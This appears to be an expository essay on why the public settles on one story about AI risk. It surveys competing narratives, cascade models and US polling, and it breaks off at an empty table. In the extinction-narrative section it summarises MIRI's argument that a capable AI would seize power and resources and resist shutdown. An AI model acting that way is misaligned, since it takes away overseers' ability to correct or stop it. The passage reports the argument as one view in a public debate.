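# How the public comes to hold a single story about AI risk

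## The stories on offer and what it means to hold only one

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually concerned with things that have not happened yet. Few people can judge for themselves what the technology will do in ten years, so they pick up expectations from news reports, social media, films, politicians and friends. Those expectations tend to come as stories, such as that AI will kill everyone, is already hurting people, will make everyone rich, is mostly marketing, or will spread slowly, as electricity did. Communication researchers call such a story a *narrative*. A narrative about AI is an account of where the technology is heading that links causes, actors and an ending, and implies what people should do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) treats the whole debate over AI's dangers as a dispute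 between narratives that interpret the danger differently.

Commentators often assume that a person can hold only one story about AI risk. The headline of Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, depends on this assumption, since talk of an apocalypse can distract people from data centers and AI weapons only if belief in one danger reduces attention to the other. The assumption may be true, but it is a factual claim about the public, and testing it requires a list of the stories and some agreement on what counts as holding only one.

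### Five stories

In the extinction narrative, AI leaves humanity dead or powerless. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, sets out the argument. AI companies want systems that can do anything a human can do, and progress will not stop at the human level. A system that can carry out long and difficult projects must pursue its goals doggedly. A capable enough system would gather power and resources and act to prevent a shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Developers train such systems without designing their inner workings, and have no reliable way to give them the right goals. MIRI concludes that governments must halt development. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares brought the argument to a wide readership in a 2025 book. Their claim, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If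 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that losing control is "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI. People inside the industry also tell this story. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported.

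In the present-harms narrative, the damage has already begun, and executives and officials are responsible. Senator Markey's office gives one version in its *AI Accountability Agenda*, which includes proposals on work, children's safety, biased automated decisions, health care and data centers' energy use. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the underlying problem as the unaccountable power of a few firms, whether or not their chatbots are useful. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru used the language of extinction against the companies and described their conduct as "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules that will bind them. People who tell this story want regulators and courts to act now, often under existing laws.

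The abundance narrative features the same powerful machines as the extinction narrative but ends happily. In this story, AI matches or surpasses people at nearly every task within a few years, cures disease and creates enough wealth for everyone. Morris (2026), in *VET*, traces the story to company leaders and their investors: Sam Altman of OpenAI in "The Gentle Singularity", Dario Amodei of Anthropic in "Machines of Loving Grace", and the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen in their own essays. Elon Musk has predicted that work and money will stop mattering within about a decade. Many AI chief executives expect a century of progress in the next few years, according to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The practical advice that goes with this story is to build quickly.

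People who hold the overhyped narrative think companies are selling something they do not have. The linguist Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the name has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was "a marketing term" from its first use, in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. *The AI Con*, which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, presents chatbots as machines that produce fluent text without understanding any of it. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues more narrowly that the current method of training ever larger neural networks will fail and that researchers should build in explicit knowledge and logic. The strong form of this story no longer accurately describes what the systems can do. Morris lists solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, security flaws that human experts had missed, and coding tools that software companies now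 expect their staff to use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the remaining story in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They expect its economic and social effects to be large but to take decades to arrive, because firms, professions and governments change slowly. The word "normal" has misled some readers, since Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they never meant "nothing to see here". They argue that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so society has many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. They want institutions that can absorb shocks and adapt. Some critics of AI also reject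 the label, including the writer Audrey Watters (2026), in a talk to educators titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

The people who tell these stories often combine them. Altman and Amodei wrote two of the best-known abundance essays, and both signed the 2023 statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) dismisses Coxon's scenario but also says that AI is already causing harm. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works mainly on present problems, says it takes long-term risks seriously too. Even Markey's list of harms ends with a proposal for "Sharing the AI Wealth", which assumes that AI will create wealth. Since people who tell these stories professionally combine them, their audiences probably do too.

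### Frames and p(doom)

A *frame* is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message emphasizes, and it is smaller than a narrative. A report on a new data center can lead with electricity bills or with construction jobs. Either choice frames the building without telling a story about where AI is heading. The same frame can serve rival narratives. For example, "Machines will do our jobs" can begin a story of ruin or one of leisure. Sociologists use the word more broadly. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, define frames as interpretive schemas, the mental patterns that groups use to make sense of a new thing, and describe "framing contests" in which professionals, journalists and users each push the pattern they favor. The narrower meaning suits experiments better, because a researcher can change which aspect a message emphasizes and hold everything else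 constant.

People who discuss extinction often summarize their view as a *p(doom)*, their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. MIRI's research leaders put extinction at "upward of 90%". Morris reports figures of 10%, 20% and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose early work underlies today's systems. These numbers are hard to compare. MIRI's is conditional on governments making no aggressive policy response soon. One of the Hinton estimates that MIRI quotes, 10%, covers the next 20 years, while another, "more than 50%", has no date attached and concerns "the existential threat", which may include outcomes short of extinction. A survey that asks the public for a p(doom) has to specify the event, the period and the conditions, or respondents will each assume different ones. The number also doesn't show which story a person believes.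 Two people may both say 10% when one is imagining a rogue machine and the other a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

### Morris's three dimensions

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers a framework called VET for comparing the stories by the beliefs they contain. *Valence* is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is. *Effectiveness* is how well the speaker thinks it works, judged by its accuracy, its reliability, and how it compares with people. *Trajectory* is how fast the speaker expects change, with separate speeds for technical progress, adoption, and impact on society. Morris uses these three dimensions to sort American media discourse into four narratives.

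| Morris's name | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Tellers she cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Altman, Amodei, Khosla, Andreessen |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares, Hinton |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna, Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor, the roboticist Rodney Brooks |

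Hype and Doom differ only in valence. Kapoor and colleagues similarly complain that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its leaders' belief that the technology will overcome every obstacle. In most narratives effectiveness and trajectory go together, and Morris merges them in her two-by-two grid. She otherwise keeps them separate because of Normalcy, whose holders grant that AI works fairly well but still expect slow change. In their newest statement, Kapoor and colleagues, who hold the Normalcy view, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while institutions hold back the effects, so one of Morris's three speeds is fast and the other two are slow.

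The present-harms narrative has no row of its own. Morris places much of it under Denial, where she finds a tension because critics say both that AI does not work and that it will spread fast enough to hurt people. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) offers an answer by blaming exaggerated claims for the use of unready systems in war and medicine. Buyers act on what they believe a product can do, so a weak product can spread quickly. But the present-harms narrative does not require AI to be weak. A worker who expects to lose a job to a very capable system thinks AI is bad, strong and fast, and so falls in the Doom quadrant of Morris's grid without believing in extinction. The three dimensions record attitudes but not who does the harm or how the story ends, so researchers who want to know which narrative a person holds have to ask about those as well.

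Other scholars divide the stories differently. *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), the University of Stuttgart's summary of an article by Gilardi and colleagues, lists four: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and a "balanced" view that takes both kinds of risk seriously. This list includes present harms but not the overhyped story. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three groups: believers in existential risk, accelerationists and critical scholars. All these lists are based on what public figures write, so none shows that the public divides along the same lines. The "balanced" category also implies that some people hold two stories at once.

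### Three tests for a single narrative

A person holds a *single narrative*, in the strong sense, when one story excludes its rivals (exclusivity), organises that person's answers to separate questions (organisation), and lasts (persistence). A story can meet any two of these conditions without the third, so each needs its own test.

Two distinctions about data matter for all of them. The first is how participants are recruited. In a *probability sample*, researchers draw people at random from the whole population, giving everyone a known chance of selection, so the likely sampling error can be calculated. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for small rewards. Pollsters can weight a panel to match the population on age or education, but they cannot be sure of correcting for whatever made its members join, such as comfort with technology,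 which could bias a study of AI. The second distinction is whether the data can establish cause. If a survey finds that people who read a lot about extinction also worry about it more, the reading may have caused the worry, or they may read about it because they were already worried. In a *randomised experiment*, researchers assign messages to people by chance, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the message. An experiment on an opt-in panel can therefore give a sound answer about cause among its participants, though the effect may be larger or smaller in the whole population.

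**Exclusivity** means that more concern about one risk goes with less concern about others. Testing for it requires each person to rate several risks separately. Asking people which danger worries them most forces a choice, and so creates the exclusivity the question is supposed to detect. Separate ratings can still hide a real trade-off, because anxious people and people who habitually pick high numbers rate everything as serious. Subtracting each person's average rating does not solve this, because it creates negative correlations whatever people believe. With five risks whose adjusted scores vary equally, the average correlation between them is always −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how far two ratings rise and fall together. It is better to ask about unrelated dangers too, such as crime or disease, and compare people who worry about those equally. An experiment can test the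 distraction claim directly, as Hoes and Gilardi did, by giving some people an extinction story and checking whether their concern about present harms drops.

**Organisation** means that knowing which story a person believes helps to predict their answers on other subjects. To test for it, researchers need to ask the same people many questions that don't restate one another. Using Morris's dimensions, for example, a survey could ask whether AI is good or bad, whether it works well or badly, and whether change will be fast or slow, which gives eight possible combinations of answers. If each question splits the public evenly and the answers are unrelated, each combination will hold an eighth of the respondents. If stories organise opinion, nearly everyone will give one of the few combinations that match a story. Even that pattern would not be proof, because, as Morris notes, feelings about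 AI can reflect feelings about capitalism, the military or Donald Trump. Researchers must therefore also check whether the story predicts anything that party, age and general trust in technology do not.

**Persistence** means that the same person gives the same account months later, so measuring it requires interviewing that person again. Repeated polls of different people, which make up most of the published record on opinion about AI, can't measure it. If 40% of the public believes the extinction narrative in January and 40% in July, they may be the same people. Or everyone may answer afresh each time with a 40% chance of saying yes. In that case, only about 160 people in every 1,000 would say yes twice, and most of the January believers would say no in July and be replaced by others. The poll results would be identical in both cases. Totals reveal much about individuals only when nearly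 everyone gives the same answer.

A panel study returns to the same people, whether or not they opted in. Anthis and colleagues offer a small example. They held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with the release of ChatGPT in between, and 13 people took part both times. Thirteen professionals recruited through LinkedIn don't represent the public, but the interviews let people explain themselves in their own words. Researchers need such explanations to tell whether a *narrative* persists, because a person's p(doom) may stay at 20% for two years while the reasons behind it change completely. A third round of interviews would also be useful. When an answer differs the second time, the person may have changed their mind or answered carelessly, and a third round helps to tell which. Careless answers weaken the match between any two rounds by about the same amount,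 whereas real change makes the first and third rounds differ more than neighboring ones.

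## Theories of why one story wins

Repeated interviews can show whether people keep a story about AI, but not why they adopted it rather than another. Several theories from psychology, economics and sociology offer explanations. Most were developed for other subjects, such as juries, investors and toxic waste, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Some imply that a person settles on one story and discounts the rest, while others imply only that many people will repeat the same story for a while, perhaps without believing it very firmly.

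### Choosing the story that feels right

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023) argue in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that when nobody can list the possible outcomes or calculate their probabilities, people use narratives to decide instead. They call this condition radical uncertainty, and the long-run future of AI is a good example of it. A person looks for a story that explains the available facts, judging it by rules of thumb such as whether it is simple and whether it resembles something familiar. If the story fits well, it feels right. The person then uses it to imagine a future, and the excitement or dread they feel about that future motivates a choice. People also share fragments of their stories with one another, so old stories are often available to draw on. Johnson and colleagues cite the economist Robert Shiller, who traced the fear that machines cause unemployment back to Aristotle.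 He found that the phrase "labor-saving machinery" peaked in books during the depression of the 1870s and again before the Great Depression.

The most important claim here is that people imagine one future at a time. In a 2017 experiment, Johnson and a co-author led participants to think that one government policy was likelier than another, in one version by stating the chances as 75% and 25%. Participants then forecast market prices as if the likelier policy were certain. Their forecasts depended heavily on how the 75% policy would affect the market, and not at all on how the 25% policy would.

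If people reason about AI in this way, someone who thinks slow, manageable change is the likeliest future will ignore a 10% chance of extinction. That is close to a single narrative in the strong sense. But Johnson and colleagues also report that people do weigh several possibilities when one involves danger or a moral violation, and that expertise may have the same effect. Extinction is a danger, and the present-harms narrative is full of moral accusations, so these exceptions may apply to stories about AI risk more often than the rule does.

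According to Conviction Narrative Theory, people also tend to assume that good things cause other good things and bad things cause other bad things. For example, many people think inflation and unemployment go together, although policies that lower one often raise the other. Someone who thinks about AI this way will readily believe that a technology that destroys jobs also spreads lies and might one day kill everyone. Their worries should rise and fall together, and they should reject the story about abundance. So the theory gives little support to the claim that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, even though, in the theory, people imagine one future at a time.

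In another of the group's experiments, participants read that a company's share price had changed and forecast where it would go next. They predicted a more extreme trend when they got an explanation for the change, especially one about the company's own qualities rather than outside events. This suggests that an AI accident should change people's expectations more if they read that the system's own goals caused it than if they read that a careless operator did. Researchers could easily test this prediction.

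A researcher could test the one-at-a-time claim by describing two AI futures, one with a 75% chance and one with a 25% chance, and varying only how the less likely one turns out. If people's forecasts shift in proportion, they are averaging across stories, and the claim is wrong. Neither future should be dangerous, because defenders of the claim could then appeal to the exception for dangerous futures. Some of the existing evidence for the claim is weak. Tuckett interviewed 52 money managers, who explained their trades through stories, but people who have to account for a decision usually tell a story however they made it. Johnson and colleagues accept that interviews can't settle the matter. *Psychological frameworks augment even classical decision theories* (2023), a published commentary, objects that classical decision theory assumes so little about psychology that it need not conflict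 with their account. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the one-at-a-time claim, which is about what people take into account.

### How the evidence falls into line

According to the theory of coherence-based reasoning, evidence shapes a person's conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also changes how strong each piece of evidence looks. Holyoak and Simon (1999) argued for this two-way influence in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. The usual view is that people assess each piece of evidence first and then draw a conclusion.

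Researchers gave 54 students an invented case in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor, Smith, for libel. Smith had posted a gloomy message about Quest on an internet bulletin board, and the company then collapsed. The sides disputed six points, including whether the message was true, what Smith's motive was, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't. Before hearing about the case, the students rated the same questions in unconnected settings, and their answers were mostly unrelated. Only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the later verdict were significantly positive then, compared with 20 after the verdict. Once the researchers had set aside six students who changed sides, 26 favored Quest and 22 favored Smith, yet three quarters of the students were highly confident.

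The change is clearest in the two comparisons. At first, students who thought the internet resembled a newspaper were slightly more likely to think it resembled a telephone system too (a correlation of 0.28). By the end the correlation was −0.65, meaning that students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other. Holyoak and Simon also told some students to hold off their verdict until another judge had ruled, and asked them to rate the arguments while they waited. Their ratings had already moved, so the students were not just justifying a final decision. However, they had already stated which way they were leaning, and that may have been enough of a commitment to start the process. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports a later study of another legal case, in which participants who changed their preferred decision also changed their reading of the facts to match.

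People compare AI to nuclear weapons and to electricity, and someone without a firm view can find both comparisons reasonable. The theory predicts that once that person decides governments should halt AI development, the comparison with electricity will start to look foolish. It also predicts that their answers will shift on questions that have little to do with a halt, such as whether chatbots are useful or whether company leaders are sincere. Of the theories discussed here, this one best explains how a story could come to shape a person's other answers. It also suggests that the process might begin with an opinion someone held long before they thought about AI, such as a distrust of large companies. The only early rating that predicted the students' verdicts was about whether the law should regulate the internet.

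The experiment is limited in an important way because the students had to choose between two sides, and few people ever have to reach a verdict on AI. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) restricts the theory to tasks in which someone combines many considerations into one conclusion, and stresses that the process usually serves people well. Answers to different questions about AI should therefore line up among people who have had to take a side, for instance by voting on a local data center, and much less among everyone else. A researcher could test this by asking a panel a range of questions about AI, having a random half choose a policy, and then asking everyone the questions again. If the correlations between answers rise no more in that half than in the other, the theory fails for AI.

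In a follow-up experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked 19 students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier. Those who had found for Smith remembered starting out much more favorable to him than they had been. The sample was tiny, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. But if the effect holds more widely, asking people how long they have held a belief about AI won't show whether it has lasted.

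### Absorption and the wish for an answer

People absorbed in a story are less likely to stop and object than people reading an argument. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this absorption *transportation*, a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story. They proposed that it persuades by reducing counterargument, making events feel like personal experience, and attaching readers to the characters. In three of their four experiments, participants read a true account of a psychiatric patient who killed a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and found fewer false notes in it. Whether the researchers labeled a story as fact or fiction made little difference.

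Most of this evidence is correlational, and people may become absorbed more easily in a story they already agree with. Green and Brock's fourth experiment gives stronger evidence because it used reading instructions to change how absorbed people became. Readers who were less absorbed also shifted their beliefs less. A recent review, *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), describes attention as rising and falling during a story, and adds that contrary personal experience can interrupt this absorption and make people read critically.

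According to transportation theory, AI stories with characters and a plot have an advantage. The extinction narrative has both, and nobody has personal experience of superintelligence that would contradict it. A person whose child became attached to a chatbot can tell an equally absorbing story about present harms. The view of AI as normal technology is at a disadvantage because decades of gradual institutional change offer few characters and little suspense. The view that AI is overhyped conflicts with the experience of people who find chatbots useful every day. Transportation would explain nothing about AI opinion if a film about rogue AI changed beliefs no more than a plain list of the same claims, and if the most absorbed viewers changed their beliefs no more than the bored ones. Even a positive result would not show that the public settles on a single story, because the same viewer could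 be just as absorbed in a different film the following week.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski's work on the need for closure deals more directly with whether a story lasts. He defines this need as a desire for a firm answer to a question, any answer, rather than confusion and ambiguity. It varies between people and rises when someone is tired or short of time. Kruglanski and Donna Webster described its effects as seizing and freezing, in which a person seizes on the first usable answer and then freezes on it, paying less attention to later information. Applied to AI, this implies that the order in which people hear the stories matters, and that those with a high need for closure will hold fewer stories and keep them longer. They may also prefer stories that end in extinction or abundance to those that leave the ending open.

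A panel study could test this by measuring people's need for closure at the start and interviewing them several times afterwards. If high scorers found just as many stories plausible as low scorers, and changed their minds just as often, the theory would be wrong about AI. The theory explains less about which story wins, because "the experts will sort it out" also ends ambiguity, and someone who wants to stop thinking about AI may find that answer the most attractive.

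### An information cascade, step by step

These theories start with a person who has already heard a story. Which stories a person hears, and how widely believed they seem, depends on other people. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on a simple model of this influence. The model shows how a crowd of sensible people can settle on a false belief without anyone lying or panicking.

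Suppose the danger from AI is either real or not, and both are equally likely at first. People speak one at a time, each choosing "alarm" or "no alarm". Each person has a private signal, perhaps a talk with a programmer or a bad experience with a chatbot, that is correct with probability 2/3. They hear earlier choices but don't learn the signals behind them. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

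Ana speaks first and follows her signal. If she says "alarm" and Ben's signal agrees, he says "alarm" too. If his signal disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. After Ana says "alarm", Ben says it too with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6 when the danger is real, and 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 when it isn't. Multiplying by the probability that Ana says "alarm" gives the probability of two alarms, which is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 when the danger is real and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 when it isn't. After two alarms, the odds in favor of danger are therefore 5 to 2, a probability of 5/7.

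Cleo comes third, and her signal is "no alarm". That signal is twice as likely when there is no danger, so it halves the odds of danger to 5 to 4. She still puts the probability of danger at 5/9, so she says "alarm" against her own evidence. She would also have said "alarm" if her signal had agreed, so later speakers learn nothing from her choice. Every later speaker faces the same situation as Cleo, so they all copy and their private evidence never comes out, which is called an *information cascade*.

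| First two choices | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "alarm" | 5/9 | 2/9 | Everyone says "alarm" |
| One of each | 2/9 | 2/9 | The next person starts afresh |
| Both "no alarm" | 2/9 | 5/9 | Everyone says "no alarm" |

The table gives the chance that the crowd ends up wrong. Suppose there is no danger, and let *w* be the probability of a false "alarm" cascade. The first two people start one with probability 2/9. They disagree with probability 2/9, in which case everyone can infer that their signals conflicted, and the process restarts with the same chance *w* of going wrong. So *w* = 2/9 + (2/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 2/7, or about 29%. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a general formula for the probability of a correct cascade when signals have accuracy *p*, which is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. With *p* = 2/3 it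 gives 5/7, which equals 1 − *w*.

Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, and following the crowd lowers that only to 29%. If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, a large crowd would almost certainly get the answer right. Cascades also form quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800.

If the danger is real, the crowd likewise has a 2/7 chance of settling on "no alarm", so false reassurance is as likely as false panic. Once started, a cascade continues whether or not its claim is true. The model favors the truth a little at the start, since 5 in 7 cascades are correct, but a larger crowd doesn't improve those odds. A newcomer who hears a million people say "alarm" should put the probability of danger at 5/7, the same as after hearing two.

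That figure of 5/7, or 71%, is far from conviction, but it is close to the 75% that participants in Johnson's experiment treated as certain. If people do the same with AI, a cascade could lead them to find a story moderately plausible, and their habit of imagining one future at a time could turn it into a firm belief.

### Where real crowds depart from the model

In laboratory versions of this game, people trust their own signals more than the model assumes. The economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. Cleo's odds were 5 to 4, so a typical player in her place would have said "no alarm". If everyone behaved like that, and everyone knew it, copying would begin only when one side led by three, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 2/7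 to 1/9. People who stick to their own evidence make more mistakes themselves, but they reveal information that helps everyone who comes later. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about overconfident people.

Cascades are also fragile, as the example shows. Suppose a million people are saying "alarm" when a public report appears that points to "no alarm" and is as reliable as one person's private signal. The report halves the odds of danger from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person whose own signal points to "no alarm" halves them again, to 5:8, and so says "no alarm". One ordinary piece of evidence is enough because the million people contributed no more evidence than the first two. Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade, and with AI the facts change often. So if an AI story survives a series of contrary public reports, something other than an information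 cascade must be sustaining it. The processes within a person are obvious candidates.

Real people also exchange more than a yes or a no. Someone who says "I'd put it at 15%", or explains their reasons, shares part of their evidence, which keeps information flowing. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades generally disappear when people can choose from a continuous range of actions and each choice reflects what that person knows. Reposts and petition signatures are all-or-nothing, so they should be more prone to cascades than long conversations.

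The assumption that everyone has an independent signal may be the least realistic one for AI. Most people have no private evidence about superintelligence and get their impressions from the same few headlines, films and public figures. Pooling a million copies of one headline would not bring a crowd closer to the truth. In the model, prominent people can have a similar effect. If the first speaker is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everybody copies that person, and the chance of error rises from 2/7 to almost 1/3. The ancient Jewish high court, the Sanhedrin, guarded against this by having its judges vote in reverse order of seniority. Public debate about AI has no such rule, and a Nobel laureate's warning often reaches people before they have formed a view.

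Chance also matters more than a story's eventual popularity would suggest. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which separate groups could download songs and see what earlier members of their own group had chosen. The groups' popularity rankings had little in common. If AI stories spread similarly, one may lead partly because of who happened to speak first.

### Repetition and reputation

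In an information cascade, people copy others because they think the others may know something. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) adds two forces. One is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each mention of a danger makes it easier to recall and so more believable, which leads to more mentions. The other is reputation. People repeat what seems to be the accepted view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade. A striking event usually sets it off, and activists, companies or officials, with selfish or generous motives, may try to start one by fixing attention on a particular problem. Kuran and Sunstein call these people and groups availability entrepreneurs. In the AI debate, the term fits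 MIRI, its critics and the companies that promote abundance.

Easily recalled examples should help the present-harms narrative most. Every layoff that an employer blames on AI gives people another case to remember. Human extinction has never happened, so people who fear it have to draw on films, incidents in which an AI system misbehaved, and the warnings themselves. A well-known researcher's resignation may partly substitute for the missing examples.

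If people express alarm about AI because their friends expect it, they should sound more alarmed in posts under their own names than in anonymous surveys. Such a gap would suggest a reputational cascade. If there is no gap, that would suggest people mean what they post. The pressure may also differ between groups. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades that stay within a region, a demographic group or a circle of activists. The extinction narrative could therefore dominate one community and the overhyped narrative another, without either being widely accepted across the country.

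An availability cascade can start from a true claim as well as a false one, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* when applying the idea to the alarm of September 2026. Kuran and Sunstein dwell on scares they consider exaggerated, such as the one over buried chemical waste at Love Canal. But they also count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they say that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. If a belief about AI spread through a cascade, that is a reason to look for independent evidence, but the belief may still be correct.

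### Close-knit groups, institutions and worldviews

In all these models, any single contact can pass on a story. The sociologist Damon Centola, working at first with Michael Macy, argued that this is true of news but not of beliefs and behaviors that are controversial or require sacrifice. People take those up only after several contacts have done so, a pattern he calls *complex contagion*. Their spread therefore depends on whether people have contacts in common. Suppose people stand in a large circle, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and each needs two contacts to persuade them. If two neighbors start calling for a halt to AI, the next person along knows both of them and joins. The person after that then knows two supporters too, and so on around the circle. If everyone instead had four contacts scattered at random across the country, the two founders would probably have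 no contact in common, and the campaign would stop with them. Scattered contacts are better for spreading news, which people can pick up from just one contact.

So news of a warning about AI could reach nearly everyone in a few days while active commitment to the extinction narrative stayed inside close-knit communities. Testing this requires care because extra contacts help even in simple contagion. If each contact has an independent 10% chance of persuading someone, two contacts will succeed 19% of the time. Complex contagion requires the second contact to raise the figure well above that. Friends also tend to resemble one another and may reach the same view separately, so a cluster of believers is weak evidence of complex contagion.

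In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk. In their account, information about a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, agencies and social groups, and each can strengthen or weaken the signal. The public response then has ripple effects, including new laws, lost sales and distrust of related technologies, which can do more damage than the original event. The framework helps trace how an accident in one laboratory might turn public opinion against a whole industry. It is hard to refute, because a strong public reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. The word "amplification" also implies that the risk has a true size to compare the reaction with. Experts can estimate that size for a chemical spill, but they disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI, so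 nobody can say whether the public is exaggerating that danger or playing it down.

According to cultural cognition, a theory associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people accept or dismiss a danger depending on what it would imply for the kind of society they favor. Those who value free enterprise and established authority tend to doubt risks that would justify restricting business, while those who value equality and collective responsibility tend to believe in them. On this view, a story wins within a group because it suits the group, and it lasts because giving it up would mean siding with opponents.

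Kahan developed the argument partly in opposition to Sunstein. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) attributes differences in what groups and nations fear mainly to the examples that come to mind in each, to cascades, and to the tendency of like-minded groups to grow more extreme. If he is right, many public fears are mistakes, and it makes sense to protect regulators from them, as he and Kuran had proposed. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) reply that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live, and that leaving them to expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. For AI, the disagreement affects whether a government should treat public alarm as a mistake to correct or as a judgment about how much power AI companies ought to have.

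The two accounts also make different predictions, which researchers could test by showing the same report of an AI accident to people with different values. If memorable examples drive fear, worry should rise in every group. If cultural cognition is right, worry should rise among people who already want to restrain business but hardly change, or even fall, among those who don't. Everyone has to see the same report because the groups normally get different news, which could also explain a difference in worry. A new issue may need time to acquire a cultural meaning, so a similar rise in every group today would count against cultural cognition only if it lasted after politicians had taken sides.

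## What surveys show about how many worries people hold

If most people settle on one story about AI, surveys should show that people who fear extinction care less about jobs or deepfakes, and that a person's answer to one question about AI helps predict their other answers. Most pollsters just want to find out whether the public likes AI, but some of their questions also show whether one person can hold several worries at once.

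### Six surveys with the same question

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked US adults six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results in percentages.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
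| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern jumped 14 percentage points in the months after ChatGPT appeared and has hardly moved since. The June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small differences since 2023 could be chance. A change of wording doesn't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech. It had dropped that description by December 2022, when the result was almost the same as in 2021.

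The flat line since 2023 hides some change, because people who were already more concerned than excited give the same answer even if they have since become alarmed. More specific questions show this change. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast. The shares who expect it to harm the environment and school education also rose sharply, mainly because of young adults. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) adds that people were especially wary of its effects on news and human relationships.

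Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which makes this a probability sample. In October, 88% of the panel members it invited took part, but the response rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it (Park 2026, *Methodology*). People who are willing to answer surveys for years may differ from their neighbors in ways that weighting can't correct.

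Opt-in polls can have much larger errors. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) mentions one in which a fifth of US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its random panel, and only 3% of that age group said so.

### How the answer options change the result

For that reason, Roser, who writes for the research website Our World in Data, used only probability samples when he compared five American surveys from 2026.

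| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
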